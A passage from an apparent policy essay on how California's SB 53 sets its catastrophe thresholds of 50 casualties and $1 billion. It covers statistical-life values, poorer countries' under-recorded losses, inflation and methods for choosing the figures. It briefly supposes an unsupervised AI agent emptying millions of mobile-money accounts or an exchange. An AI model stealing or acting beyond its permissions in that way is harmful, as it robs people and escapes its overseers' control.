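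Those shares give a rough loss per death for each group. In high-income countries it is about $16 million, or $1 billion for every 62 deaths, which is close to SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. In the two poorer groups it is about $0.3 million, or $1 billion for every 3,400 deaths. A disaster with a typical mix of harm would therefore meet both tests at about the same scale in a rich country, but in a poor country it would meet the casualty test at a much smaller scale than the dollar test. A few huge events, such as the 2011 tsunami in Japan and the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, strongly influence these averages.

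Some of the gap comes from missing records. High-income countries reported losses for 53% of their disasters, but low-income countries did so for only 13%. UNISDR cites a World Bank estimate that disasters cost the world $520 billion a year, more than three times the recorded average of about $145 billion. But even if we tripled the poorer countries' recorded losses, their loss per death would still be under $1 million.

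Jones, Guha-Sapir and Tubeuf (2022), in *Human and economic impacts of natural disasters*, found that the EM-DAT disaster database lacked a total damage figure for 41.5% of disasters from 1990 to 2020, but a death toll for only 1.3%. Damage figures were more likely to be missing for lower-income countries and for disasters that killed more people. Jones and colleagues suggest that countries report human losses more fully because foreign aid depends mostly on death and injury counts. A developer estimating the damage from a hypothetical attack abroad will therefore have the least data for lower-income countries, where its estimate is most likely to fall below $1 billion.

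Missing data can't be the whole explanation, because dollar losses are higher where there is more wealth to damage. Teber, Sippel and colleagues (2026), in *Inequality in human development amplifies climate-related disaster risk*, matched about 7,000 floods, storms and other climate-related disasters to the regions they struck. The more developed regions had 76.6% of the economic output exposed to those disasters and a similar share of the losses, 78.4%. The less developed regions had 64.7% of the people exposed but 75.3% of the deaths.

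The bias also exists within countries. About 14% of the disasters hit a region in a different development class from its country as a whole. Within California, a flood has to destroy many more mobile homes in the Central Valley than beach houses in Malibu to reach $1 billion.

The dollar test is very hard to meet in Africa. In 2025, EM-DAT recorded 63 disasters on the continent, which accounted for 18.6% of the disaster deaths it recorded worldwide (about 3,100 people) but 0.7% of the losses (about $1.2 billion). The whole year's recorded losses would barely meet a test that SB 53 applies to a single incident.

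### The value of a life at a tenth of US income

The income formula from the section on official values shows what $1 billion means where people earn less. Take a place with a tenth of US income and start from the Transportation Department's 2024 VSL of $13.7 million:

| Income elasticity | Local VSL | Local deaths equal to $1 billion | Loss equal to 50 local deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13.7 million × 0.1 = about $1.4 million | About 730 | About $69 million |
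| 1.5 | $13.7 million × 0.1^1.5 = about $0.43 million | About 2,300 | About $22 million |

This table could support two opposite complaints about SB 53. One is that the law overvalues poor people's lives, because its implied rate of $20 million per casualty is about 15 times the local VSL, or 46 times at the higher elasticity. The other is that it undervalues their property, because residents would consider a $69 million loss as bad as 50 deaths, but the law doesn't count their losses until they pass $1 billion.

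The second complaint is stronger. The casualty test counts a poor person's death the same as a rich person's, and few people would want legislators to raise the death threshold for poor countries. But nobody has adjusted the dollar test to treat rich and poor people equally. It counts a dollar of damage the same everywhere, although a dollar buys more in poor countries and matters more to people with little money.

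The formula also becomes unreliable when the income gap between countries is large. Output per person in Afghanistan is roughly a two-hundredth of the US figure. An elasticity of 1 gives a VSL of about $70,000, while 1.5 gives about $5,000, a fourteenfold difference. The estimates behind both numbers come mostly from people far richer than Afghans.

### The 1995 dispute over the climate panel's figures

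Many people reject local values of a statistical life on principle, and the best-known fight over them took place in 1995. Economists drafting a chapter on the social costs of global warming for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, valued a death at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones. They based these values on what people in each place were willing and able to pay to avoid risks of death.

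Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life* that India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to ministers around the world calling the calculations "absurd and discriminatory". At a meeting in Geneva that July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries blocked a summary of the chapter as immoral and inaccurate. They wanted one value for every life, preferably the higher one. Objections came from rich countries too. The Independent reported that Sir Crispin Tickell, who advised the British prime minister on the environment, thought the figures "ludicrous" and likely to discredit the whole assessment.

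The economist David Pearce, who had helped write the chapter, refused to revise it. He accepted that a common value might be legitimate but said the IPCC had not asked for one. He saw no scientific basis for valuing every life at the top figure, and thought averaging the values would barely change the conclusions. But Times Higher Education later described a version of the summary which acknowledged that the authors would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had valued all lives equally.

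Both claims can be true, because the result depends on which equal value the economists choose. Suppose warming kills 1,000 people, 200 in rich countries and 800 in poor ones, in proportion to their populations:

- At separate values, the deaths come to 200 × $1.5 million + 800 × $100,000, or $380 million.
- At the average value of $380,000, they also come to $380 million.
- At the top value of $1.5 million, they come to $1.5 billion, about four times as much.

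Using an average value for every life changes the total only if poor countries have more than their share of deaths. Using the highest value always changes it by a large amount, and in 1995 that could have changed the advice. According to Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a pressure group, the economists' work put the damage from doubled carbon dioxide at 1.5% to 2% of world output and the cost of preventing it at more than 2%. He thought governments would conclude that they needed to do little. David Pearce denied that the chapter supported inaction.

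Meyer also found that the economists valued future deaths on the assumption that incomes in poor countries would stay low, while other IPCC work assumed that the same countries would grow richer and emit more.

The disagreement is about who pays. If the Afghan government is deciding how to spend its own budget on road safety, a low VSL is well justified, because using the American figure would take money from food and clinics that Afghans value more. That justification fails when one group creates a risk and another bears it. Rich countries have produced most of the greenhouse gases, and a villager's inability to pay for protection doesn't determine how much harm others may impose on the villager. A San Francisco company that releases a model usable anywhere in the world is in a similar position to those countries. Even economists who would use a local VSL in a poor country's own budget therefore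 have a strong reason not to apply one to AI disasters abroad.

### Ways to correct the dollar test

The delegates' remedy, one value for every life, would settle which VSL to compare with the $20 million but would not change what SB 53 covers. The act already counts casualties equally, and changing the VSL would not change house prices. A drafter who wanted one global figure would still have to choose the number. World output per person is roughly a sixth of America's, so a world-average VSL would be about $2.3 million at an income elasticity of 1. Americans would object that this undervalues them, as India objected to $100,000.

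Equity weights deal with property directly. Under this method, an analyst multiplies each loss by a factor that is larger for poorer victims, on the reasoning that they miss each dollar more:

weight = (reference income ÷ victim's income)^η

The exponent η sets how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as income rises. If η is 1, a dollar lost by someone with a tenth of the reference income counts as $10, so a $100 million loss among people at that income would meet a $1 billion test. If η is 1.5, a loss of about $32 million would be enough, and if η is 2, $10 million would be.

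The weights also offset the income adjustment to VSL, and cancel it exactly when η equals the income elasticity. If both are 1, for instance, the local VSL of $1.37 million times a weight of 10 is $13.7 million again. Someone who accepts both the income formula and matching equity weights therefore values all lives equally, as the delegates asked, without asserting this as a separate principle.

The objections to weighting are mostly practical. Economists don't agree on η, and raising it from 1 to 2 changes the local threshold tenfold. The developer would need to know who bears the loss, which isn't obvious when shareholders in London own a mine in a poor country. The choice of reference income is also political. With US income as the reference, weighting only adds disasters to the law's coverage. California's legislators would be unlikely to choose the world average, because a loss to Americans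 would then count for about a sixth of its face value at η = 1, and a cyberattack on the United States would have to destroy around $6 billion to meet the threshold.

A simpler correction is to measure the loss as a share of local income. UNDRR, the UN disaster office, gives an example from 2023, when North America lost $69.57 billion to disasters, or 0.23% of its GDP, and Micronesia lost $4.3 billion, or 46.1% of its GDP. The International Monetary Fund treats a loss of 0.5% of GDP as a major economic disaster. The Afghan earthquake qualifies, with a loss of just over 1%.

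The 0.5% standard couldn't replace the $1 billion threshold in SB 53, because half a percent of US GDP is roughly $145 billion, well above the losses from the Los Angeles fires. It could work as an additional trigger, but its main fault is that it favors small countries rather than poor ones. Half a percent of GDP is about $47 million for Micronesia but close to $20 billion for India, so a cyberattack that ruined an entire poor Indian district might not count. Using regional income would help, but drafters would then have to define the regions.

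The last option is to stop using money and count the people who lose something. EM-DAT records a disaster if it kills at least 10 people or affects at least 100, with no minimum financial loss. A threshold of, say, 5,000 people made homeless would cover both flooded valleys long before either reached $1 billion in damage. It would also suit the available data better. Jones, Guha-Sapir and Tubeuf recommend recording physical quantities first, such as buildings damaged or days without electricity, and converting them to money later if needed.

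A law that counted people "affected" would have to name a particular loss, such as a destroyed home or a month without power, because the word is too broad. By UNISDR's account, a sandstorm in China affected 100 million people in 2002, and EM-DAT warns that its total for storms in the Philippines in 2025 may count the same person several times. Even with a defined loss, a count would miss some large thefts. If an agent stole $1.1 billion from one exchange, there might be few victims, so a count of people would have to supplement the dollar test rather than replace it.

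### What the casualty test already covers

A defender of SB 53 can reply that poor people don't need a better dollar test, because the casualty test already protects them. In an attack with the earthquake's toll, the deaths alone would be 40 times the casualty threshold, and the earthquake also injured 3,631 people. Since a given disaster kills more people in a poorer country, the casualty test may even work better there than in a rich one.

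This defense also relies on developers assessing models rather than places. If a model could steal $1.1 billion from Americans, the developer has to address that risk, and the resulting safeguards should also protect people elsewhere. Safeguards protect less well when they depend on location, such as fraud monitoring that works well only in English. SB 53 requires developers to list the languages a model supports, but not to show that its safeguards work in each one.

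The defense is convincing for weapons and for cyberattacks that kill, but weaker when people lose their livelihoods and die later as a result. EM-DAT cites an estimate of 71,100 excess deaths over 30 months of drought and famine in Somalia, although drought deaths usually go unreported. If an AI agent wrecked a country's grain imports, officials might never link the later deaths to a single incident, and the property damage might be small.

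Theft is the clearest example of the gap. Suppose an unsupervised agent breaks into a mobile-money company and empties five million accounts of $100 each. The loss is $500 million and nobody dies, so SB 53's definition doesn't cover the theft and the developer doesn't have to report it, although many of the victims may have lost all their savings. If the same agent took $200,000 from each of 5,001 brokerage accounts in California, the loss would pass $1 billion, and the developer would have to report the theft.

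## How inflation and economic growth move a fixed dollar figure

SB 53's $1 billion threshold is fixed, so it represents less property damage each year as prices rise, while its 50-person threshold is unaffected. The implied exchange rate stays at $20 million per casualty, but the official VSL that people compare it with keeps growing.

### What the laws say about updating the figure

The text of SB 53 in AGORA has no clause that adjusts its dollar amounts for inflation. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar amounts each year with California's consumer prices, so the omission may have been deliberate. The $1 billion figure appears twice in SB 53, in the Business and Professions Code for developers' duties and in the Labor Code for whistleblowers. If legislators raised only the first, employees could have protection for reporting risks that their employer had no duty to assess.

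California's yearly review won't adjust the $1 billion figure for inflation or growth, because it covers only the definitions that decide which models and companies fall under the law. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments until June 1, 2026. Commenters could have brought up the figure in the form's optional input space, but the department has no mandate to recommend changing it. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of required reports, lists a due date every January 1 from 2027 to 2039, and all 13 reports have the same scope.

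The review does cover one dollar amount, the $500 million in revenue that makes a company a "large" frontier developer. Inflation lowers that threshold in real terms too. A developer with $400 million in revenue whose sales only kept pace with 3% annual inflation would cross it within eight years. The act tells the department to consider technology, scientific literature and accepted standards, but doesn't mention prices.

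The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to make them. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators replaced this power with the yearly report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 1047 would similarly have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year, according to LegiPlex, a legislative database.

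New York and Illinois also left the $1 billion figure fixed, but officials there could recommend a new one in their broader periodic reports. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, also lets an office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules to implement the law, but that probably doesn't let the office replace a number the legislature enacted.

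California's legislators could revisit the figure soon, since they can introduce bills from December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The November recommendations also include emergency shutdown orders and limits on AI systems that design their own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), and the CalMatters article adds a 48-hour deadline for incident reports. Neither account lists a change to the $1 billion. But if the state attaches a shutdown power to the present definition, a falling threshold would affect when officials can switch off a model as well as which risks a company writes about.

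### What inflation does to $1 billion

The real value of the threshold, in today's money, is:

Real value after *t* years = $1 billion ÷ (1 + π)^*t*

Here π is the yearly inflation rate.

| Yearly inflation | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $906 million | $820 million | $673 million | $552 million |
| 3% | $863 million | $744 million | $554 million | $412 million |
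| 5% | $784 million | $614 million | $377 million | $231 million |

At 3% inflation, legislators would have to raise the figure to about $1.34 billion after ten years to preserve its original value. If they don't, the implied exchange rate falls from $20 million per casualty to $14.9 million in today's money.

Rising prices make the dollar test easier to meet but don't affect the casualty test. A cyberattack that destroys $800 million of property today falls outside the definition, but the same attack on the same property would fall inside it in 2036. An attack that kills 45 people would fall outside it in either year.

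### More property to destroy

Economic growth lowers the threshold further, because a richer economy has more for an attacker to damage. Suppose the value of the property exposed to a cyberattack grows in step with the economy. With 3% inflation and 2% real growth a year, an attack that would destroy $610 million today would destroy $1 billion in ten years. Inflation accounts for the drop from $1 billion to $744 million, and growth accounts for the further drop to $610 million. With the same inflation and 10% real growth, an attack that would destroy about $287 million today would destroy $1 billion in ten years.

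The assumption may fail if AI causes the growth. Cheap AI labor could make some property, above all software, cheaper to replace. If a company lost a billion-dollar code base, agents might be able to rewrite it for a few million dollars, and a court that measured damage by the cost of repair would then find a much smaller loss. If prices in general fell by 2% a year for a decade, a fixed $1 billion threshold would be worth about $1.22 billion in today's money.

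### When the value of a life passes $20 million

The VSL grows with both prices and incomes. In money terms, its yearly growth rate is:

VSL growth = (1 + π) × (1 + *g*)^ε − 1

Here *g* is real income growth and ε is the income elasticity of VSL. With ε at 1, 3% inflation and the 1.1% real growth that HHS expects, the VSL grows by about 4% a year. The time it takes to rise from the Transportation Department's 2024 value of $13.7 million to $20 million is:

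Years = ln(20 ÷ 13.7) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

If the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life grows 4% a year from its 2024 level of $13.7 million, it will reach the threshold's $20 million per death in 9.6 years, in 2033 or 2034. At 10% a year, it will take 4.0 years, until about 2028. The department's value for 2025 was $14.2 million, up 3.6%, which is close to the slower path.

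The crossing date depends on whose VSL we use. EPA's lower value, about $12.2 million for 2025, would reach the line in about 2038 if it grew 4% a year, while the HHS high estimate of $21.5 million is already past it.

Once the official value of a statistical life (VSL) passed $20 million, 50 deaths would be valued at more than $1 billion, so the casualty test would become the harder one to meet, at least when every casualty dies. If the VSL grew 4% a year, $1 billion would equal only 33 deaths by 2044, compared with 73 in 2024. Critics could then use the official figures to argue that SB 53 sets its death threshold too high relative to its dollar threshold. But the law would still cover every disaster it covers now, because its definition doesn't use the VSL.

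An elasticity of 1 may also understate how fast the VSL would rise. In Jones's model of growth and extinction risk, a year of life is worth a multiple of yearly consumption, and that multiple increases as people get richer. It increases slowly under logarithmic utility, but almost in proportion to consumption in his next case, where the value of extra income falls faster.

If prices and life expectancy stay constant, consumption has to rise by 46% to bring the VSL from $13.7 million to $20 million with an elasticity of 1. It has to rise by about 38% in Jones's logarithmic case and by only about 19% in the next case. At 2% growth a year, a 19% rise takes nine years and a 46% rise takes 19 years.

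### How much AI might speed this up

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a January 2026 essay that sustained economic growth of 10% to 20% a year might be possible. He has a commercial interest in that being true, and he gave no model to support the range.

Economists have explored how AI could speed up growth, however. The 10% annual growth rate in Jones's model is five times the roughly 2% that the United States has averaged for 150 years. In the standard kind of model he refers to, reaching 10% would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. Human populations can't grow that fast, but companies could add AI researchers as quickly as they could build the computers to run them. Jones said that choosing such a high rate gave AI the benefit of the doubt.

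Sceptical projections are much lower. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in a 2025 paper that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.66% in total over ten years. He multiplied the estimated share of the economy's tasks for which companies could profitably use AI within the decade (about 4.6%) by the estimated average cost saving on those tasks (about 14.4%). In September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI would make the US economy 1.5% larger by 2035 than it would otherwise be. The group projected that the boost to growth would peak in the early 2030s and then fade as activity shifts toward sectors where AI helps less.

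Much of the disagreement is about that first number. Acemoglu relied on early studies of tools that helped people with separate tasks. Systems that can finish long projects alone would raise both of his figures. Sceptics can reply that most output still depends on steps that AI doesn't speed up, such as building, transport and care, and that the slowest steps limit total output.

The table adds each projection to the HHS baseline, except Amodei's, which replaces it. It treats all of the gains as income, assumes 3% inflation and an elasticity of 1, and starts from the 2025 VSL of $14.2 million.

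| Projection | Real income growth per year | VSL growth per year in money | Years until VSL passes $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS baseline | 1.1% | 4.1% | 8.5 |
| Acemoglu | 1.17% | 4.2% | 8.3 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 1.25% | 4.3% | 8.2 |
| Amodei, low end | 10% | 13.3% | 2.7 |
| Amodei, high end | 20% | 23.6% | 1.6 |

If the sceptics are right, AI brings the crossing forward by a few months, and ordinary inflation has a much larger effect. If Amodei is right, the crossing comes within three years after fast growth starts.

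Even fast economic growth might not raise the Transportation Department's value of a statistical life (VSL) much, because the department updates it using median earnings, not total output. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies and data centers, the economy could grow by 10% a year while the typical worker's pay, and therefore the VSL, hardly rose. The value of the property at risk would still grow, so the dollar test would become much easier to meet while the official value of 50 deaths stayed about the same.

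### What drift did to other figures

American law has examples of both approaches, some of them nearly side by side.

| Rule | Original figure | Later figure | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, threshold for analyzing a rule's costs | $100 million (1995) | $187 million (2025) | Yearly, by formula |
| Executive order on regulatory review, threshold for cost-benefit analysis | $100 million (1993) | $100 million (2025) | None |
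| Maximum federal penalty for a willful workplace safety violation | $70,000 (1990) | $165,514 (2025) | None until 2016, then yearly |
| Maximum charge per reactor after a nuclear accident | $63 million (1988) | About $158 million (2023) | At least every five years |
| Bank reports of cash transactions | $10,000 (law of 1970) | $10,000 (2025) | None |

The thresholds in the first two rows were set two years apart at the same dollar figure. A regulation that costs $150 million a year now exceeds the executive order's threshold but not the statute's. President Biden doubled the order's figure in 2023 and President Trump reversed that in 2025, both for reasons that had more to do with politics than inflation.

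The $10,000 threshold above which banks must report cash transactions is not indexed to inflation. Ten thousand dollars in 1970 was worth more than $80,000 in 2025 money, so a rule meant for very large transactions now covers the cash sale of a used car. Banks file around 20 million of these reports a year. GAO estimated in 2024 that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number by at least 90% in each of the previous ten years.

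SB 53 is unlikely to produce a similar flood. Cash transactions between $10,000 and $80,000 happen constantly, whereas cyberattacks that destroy between $744 million and $1 billion are very rare, and the law covers them only if a model acted in one of the listed ways. The bank rule is better evidence that legislatures can be slow to update a dollar figure. Congress left the $10,000 threshold unchanged for half a century, even though banks complained about it for much of that time.

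Inflation broadens a law when it erodes a dollar trigger, but it weakens penalties and liability caps because they are ceilings. By 2015 the $70,000 workplace penalty had lost about 44% of its value, and Congress ordered a one-time catch-up increase. The original cap on liability for a nuclear accident, $560 million in 1957, had lost nearly half its value by 1975, when Congress changed the system so that the cap could rise as more reactors opened.

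SB 53 sets both its damage threshold for a catastrophe and its maximum penalty in fixed dollars. After ten years of 3% inflation, less real damage would count as a catastrophe, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be worth only $744,000 in today's dollars. Companies would have slightly more risks to assess and less financial reason to comply.

Indexing can also fail. The formula for federal penalties uses the October consumer price index, which the government did not publish in 2025 because of a shutdown.

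### The case for leaving the figure alone

Someone who worries about AI could welcome the drift. A law with a fixed dollar figure covers more as models become more capable and dangerous, without another vote in Sacramento. This helps because legislatures tend to neglect old statutes. The threshold also falls slowly at ordinary inflation rates. Even with 10% annual real growth on top of that inflation, a $1 billion attack in ten years would be equivalent to a $287 million attack today, which few people would call trivial.

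There is also a practical argument against indexing, which is that three states share the same definition and developers value that. If California indexed its figure and the other two didn't, companies would soon face two thresholds across the three laws, and the difference would rarely decide a case.

The weakness of the first argument is that inflation is unrelated to what AI models can do. Prices could rise by 8% in a year when models barely improve, or stay flat while models become much more dangerous. Inflation also widens only the dollar test, though anyone who thinks the law should tighten as models improve has at least as much reason to want the 50-casualty figure lowered. Legislators halved that figure in 2025 by amending the bill, and any further cut would also need an amendment.

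## Setting the two numbers on purpose

Anyone drafting a definition of catastrophe should decide which losses count toward the dollar threshold before deciding how high to set it. The same cyberattack can cost $20 million or $5 billion depending on whether lost sales count, so a threshold chosen too early may be based on the wrong losses.

### Whether to have a dollar test

A law that covered only weapons could use only a casualty test. For broader laws, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the unit could vary with the risk, with economic damage as the threshold for cyberattacks and casualties for biological threats. The Senate version of SB 1047 worked in much the same way. When no kind of harm has two tests, nobody can calculate a price per life by dividing one threshold by the other.

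That arrangement would miss a radiological attack that hurts nobody and a cyberattack that kills hospital patients. To close both gaps, the drafter has to apply both tests to every kind of harm, as SB 53 does, and then decide how the two tests relate.

Neither number accounts for probability. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set a tolerance for severity multiplied by probability over a period of time. Their model is aviation, where the FAA requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one plane. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI-assisted attack nearly that precisely. For now, a drafter could keep a phrase like SB 53's "foreseeable and material" and require each company to publish the probability it treats as material.

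### Which losses it counts

*U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* has a definition of losses worth imitating. It lists what it counts, including business interruption and damage to buildings and their contents, vehicles, roads, power lines and crops. It also lists what it leaves out, such as healthcare costs, environmental damage, losses passed along supply chains and the value of a statistical life (VSL). NOAA, the federal weather and oceans agency, kept the record until 2025, and the nonprofit Climate Central now maintains it.

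Leaving out healthcare costs and the VSL keeps deaths and injuries from counting in both tests. An AI law would also need to include stolen money and exclude falls in market prices. The hardest choice is whether to count business interruption. Counting it would cover the week-long card outage that cost shops $5 billion in sales, but lost income is hard to measure and can keep growing for years. A drafter who includes it should set a time limit, such as 30 days.

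### Anchoring on the value of a statistical life

At the Transportation Department's 2024 VSL of $13.7 million, 50 deaths are worth $685 million. A drafter who wants the two tests to start at harms of equal value would set the dollar threshold at that figure or round it to $700 million. Adding a factor for catastrophe aversion, with an exponent between 0.84 and 1.2, could put the threshold between $366 million and $1.5 billion. Most surveys find no such aversion among the public, so the best-supported choice is to apply no factor. A drafter who wants one should state its size and the evidence for it.

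If the casualty test counts serious injuries equally with deaths, 50 casualties are worth at most $685 million without a premium. The department's injury scale values about 475 serious injuries the same as 50 deaths, so a drafter could restore the balance by requiring that many injuries. But that would exclude many attacks whose victims survive, so it may be better to count injuries generously and acknowledge that the tests are unequal.

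### Matching the frequency of past disasters

Another method treats two harms as equally catastrophic if they are equally rare. It has three steps:

1. Take a record of past disasters that gives both deaths and losses.
2. Count the disasters that exceed the casualty test, and call the number *n*.
3. Rank the disasters by cost. The cost of the *n*th costliest is the matching dollar test.

A drafter can use NOAA's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather & Climate Disasters 1980-2024* to set a dollar threshold that is as hard to meet as a 50-death threshold in the United States. From 1998 to 2024 it lists 329 events that cost at least $1 billion in 2024 dollars, and 37 of them killed more than 50 people. The 37th costliest event, a tornado outbreak in May 2011, cost $12.7 billion, so the matching dollar threshold would be nearly $13 billion.

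The result depends on which events count. Droughts, heat waves and wildfire seasons last for months, so they are not single incidents, and the second row of the table leaves them out. NOAA's list omits disasters that killed many people but cost less than $1 billion, and all disasters unrelated to weather, such as the 2003 nightclub fire in Rhode Island that killed 100 people. The third row shows the result if the list is missing 25 such events.

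| Events counted, 1998–2024 | Casualty test | Events that exceed it | Matching dollar test | Rate per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | More than 50 deaths | 37 | $12.7 billion | $254 million |
| Without droughts, heat waves and wildfire seasons | More than 50 deaths | 25 | $13.4 billion | $268 million |
| Same, with 25 missing events added | More than 50 deaths | 50 | $5.3 billion | $106 million |
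| All | More than 100 deaths | 20 | $26.7 billion | $267 million |

Even with the missing events, the match is more than five times SB 53's dollar test. A match of $1 billion would be right only if the United States had had roughly 290 disasters in 27 years that each killed more than 50 people. The years before 1998 don't suggest a very different pattern. *The Deadliest Billion Dollar Natural Disasters in US History* (24/7 Wall St., 2022) counted 24 events with at least 100 deaths between 1980 and mid-2022, nine of them in the 18 years through 1997 and 15 after that.

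In the weather record, $1 billion is a much lower threshold than 50 deaths. Billion-dollar events happened about nine times as often, and many were hailstorms that killed nobody. The ratio in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is easier to justify by how often events exceed each figure than by the VSL. At the lowest readings of its two figures, 2,000 people and $200 billion, only Hurricane Maria, which killed 2,981 people, exceeds the first, and only Hurricane Katrina, which cost $201.3 billion, exceeds the second. One event for each figure is weak evidence, but it could help justify a ratio that OpenAI has never explained.

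I would not use this method to set the number, because frequency measures how unusual a harm is, not how bad it is. Americans receive storm warnings and live in sturdy buildings, so storms there destroy a lot of property for each person they kill, and the match mostly reflects that protection. The answer also varies with the hazard. According to NOAA's *Summary Stats* (2025), severe storms caused 203 billion-dollar events and 2,145 deaths, about 11 deaths each, while tropical cyclones caused 67 events and 7,211 deaths, about 108 each. A biological attack would not resemble either kind of storm.

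The record also counts only deaths, while SB 53 counts serious injuries too. In 2023, hail injured about 100 people at a Colorado concert, part of an event for which NOAA lists 8 deaths. If serious injuries were counted, more events would meet the casualty test, which would lower the match.

### Working from scenarios

The drafter can also list events and decide which of them the law should cover if an AI model had contributed in one of the listed ways. Each threshold then has to fall between the largest harm the law should leave out and the smallest it should cover. Suppose a drafter makes these choices about four real attacks:

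| Event | Harm | Cover a similar AI-assisted event? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | 5 dead, 17 ill | No |
| Sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, 1995 | 13 dead and about 50 seriously injured, by common counts | Yes |
| Theft from Bangladesh's central bank, 2016 | $81 million | No |
| Theft from the Bybit exchange, 2025 | About $1.5 billion | Yes |

The casualty test can then be anywhere from 22 to about 62 people, and 50 is within that range. Counting injuries includes the Tokyo attack, which a test of 50 deaths alone would leave out.

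The dollar test has a much wider range, from $81 million to $1.5 billion. With 50 casualties, the implied exchange rate could be anything from $1.6 million to $30 million per person. More cases would narrow the range. For example, if the drafter decided the law should also cover a theft like the one from the Ronin cryptocurrency network in 2022, about $620 million, SB 53's $1 billion threshold would be too high.

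This method gives reasons that a legislator can explain in a sentence, and it requires no opinion about the price of a life. Its weakness is that AI may cause disasters unlike any on the list. Campos and colleagues recommend risk modeling, in which developers break a scenario into steps and experts estimate how likely each one is. A drafter could use these models to add events that haven't happened yet.

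The three methods work best together. Drafters can use scenarios to set the casualty test and a range for the dollar test, then use the VSL to choose a figure within that range. In this example, $700 million is well within the range. Finally, they can compare frequencies to check whether one test would account for nearly all the events that qualify.

### Combining partial harms

Under SB 53, a disaster with 49 deaths and $999 million in damage is not a catastrophe. A combined score would cover it:

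Score = people killed or seriously injured ÷ 50 + losses ÷ $1 billion

If every event scoring above 1 counts, this one does, with a score of 0.98 + 0.999 = 1.979. So does an event with 20 deaths and $700 million in losses, which scores 1.1. Everything SB 53's two tests cover would still count.

The score is harder to apply than separate tests, which require an accurate damage figure only when losses are near $1 billion. Under the score, an event with 30 deaths qualifies only if losses passed $400 million, and official estimates for one disaster can differ by a factor of two. Lawyers would also have more to dispute, since each additional injury would lower the amount of damage required.

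The score would also write a price per life into law. It would count $20 million of damage as one casualty, the rate implied by SB 53's two numbers, which the act itself never applies. Swiss officials publish such a price for their risk analysis, but American legislators would have to defend one in an election campaign.

A simpler fix is to keep both tests and add a third for events that get more than halfway to both thresholds, with more than 25 casualties and more than $500 million in losses. The disaster with 49 deaths and $999 million in losses would then count. If each death is valued at $13.7 million, the largest combined loss that could go uncounted would fall from $1.685 billion to about $1.34 billion. This version would still give odd results near its cutoffs, but an official could apply it with rough figures for casualties and losses.

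### Updating the figures and recording the reasons

NOAA adjusted each weather disaster's cost for consumer prices before comparing it with $1 billion. Without that adjustment, 28 of the 329 events on its list would have fallen short. One was a tornado outbreak in November 2002 that killed 28 people and cost $0.7 billion, or $1.3 billion in 2024 dollars. With a fixed threshold, the same storm would count as a billion-dollar disaster today but not in 2002.

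A drafter who anchors the dollar test on the VSL could also index it to the VSL. With 3% inflation and 1.1% real income growth, $685 million would become $1.03 billion after ten years, compared with $921 million if it followed prices alone. Indexing to the VSL would keep the figure equal to 50 deaths, but it would tie a state law to a federal agency's method, which the agency could change or abandon. Consumer prices are a safer index, as long as someone compares the result with the VSL every few years.

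The drafter should publish a short explanation with the numbers, covering:

- the events that each number is meant to include and exclude;
- the source of the relation between them, such as a named agency's VSL for a named year;
- the reason for the weight given to injuries;
- whether the ratio is meant as a price.

Campos and colleagues similarly think developers should justify and document any significant departure from the risk tolerances of other industries, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. Later changes need reasons too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time, and that without change logs and justifications, outsiders can't easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation. Changes to a statute are also hard to judge without stated reasons. Publishing reasons gives opponents something to attack,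 but if none are published, readers will guess at them, as they have with the $20 million.

### Signs of a badly set pair

A test that almost never matters is a warning sign, and a drafter can check for one by running both tests over a list of past disasters. If a law combined SB 53's threshold of 50 people with OpenAI's threshold of $200 billion, 37 of the 329 weather events would meet the casualty test on deaths alone, but only Katrina would meet the dollar test, which would therefore rarely matter.

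Another is an amendment that changes only one number, as when California and New York halved their casualty tests. Under the VSL method, lowering the casualty test from 100 deaths to 50 would also have cut the dollar test from $1.37 billion to $685 million, and under the frequency method, from $26.7 billion to $12.7 billion. Only the scenario method can justify changing one number, and the drafter should then be able to name the event that the new threshold adds.

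Vague wording can also make a pair of thresholds unusable. "Mass casualties" and "hundreds of billions" are the obvious examples, but "serious injury" and "single incident" also cause trouble if the law doesn't define them. A drafter can test the wording by giving two lawyers the same description of a disaster and asking each whether it meets the definition. If they disagree about what the words mean, rather than about the facts, the drafter should rewrite the definition.

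### A specimen clause

The following clause is the author's illustration and does not come from any bill. It covers only the size of the harm, so a law would still need to say what the model has to do.

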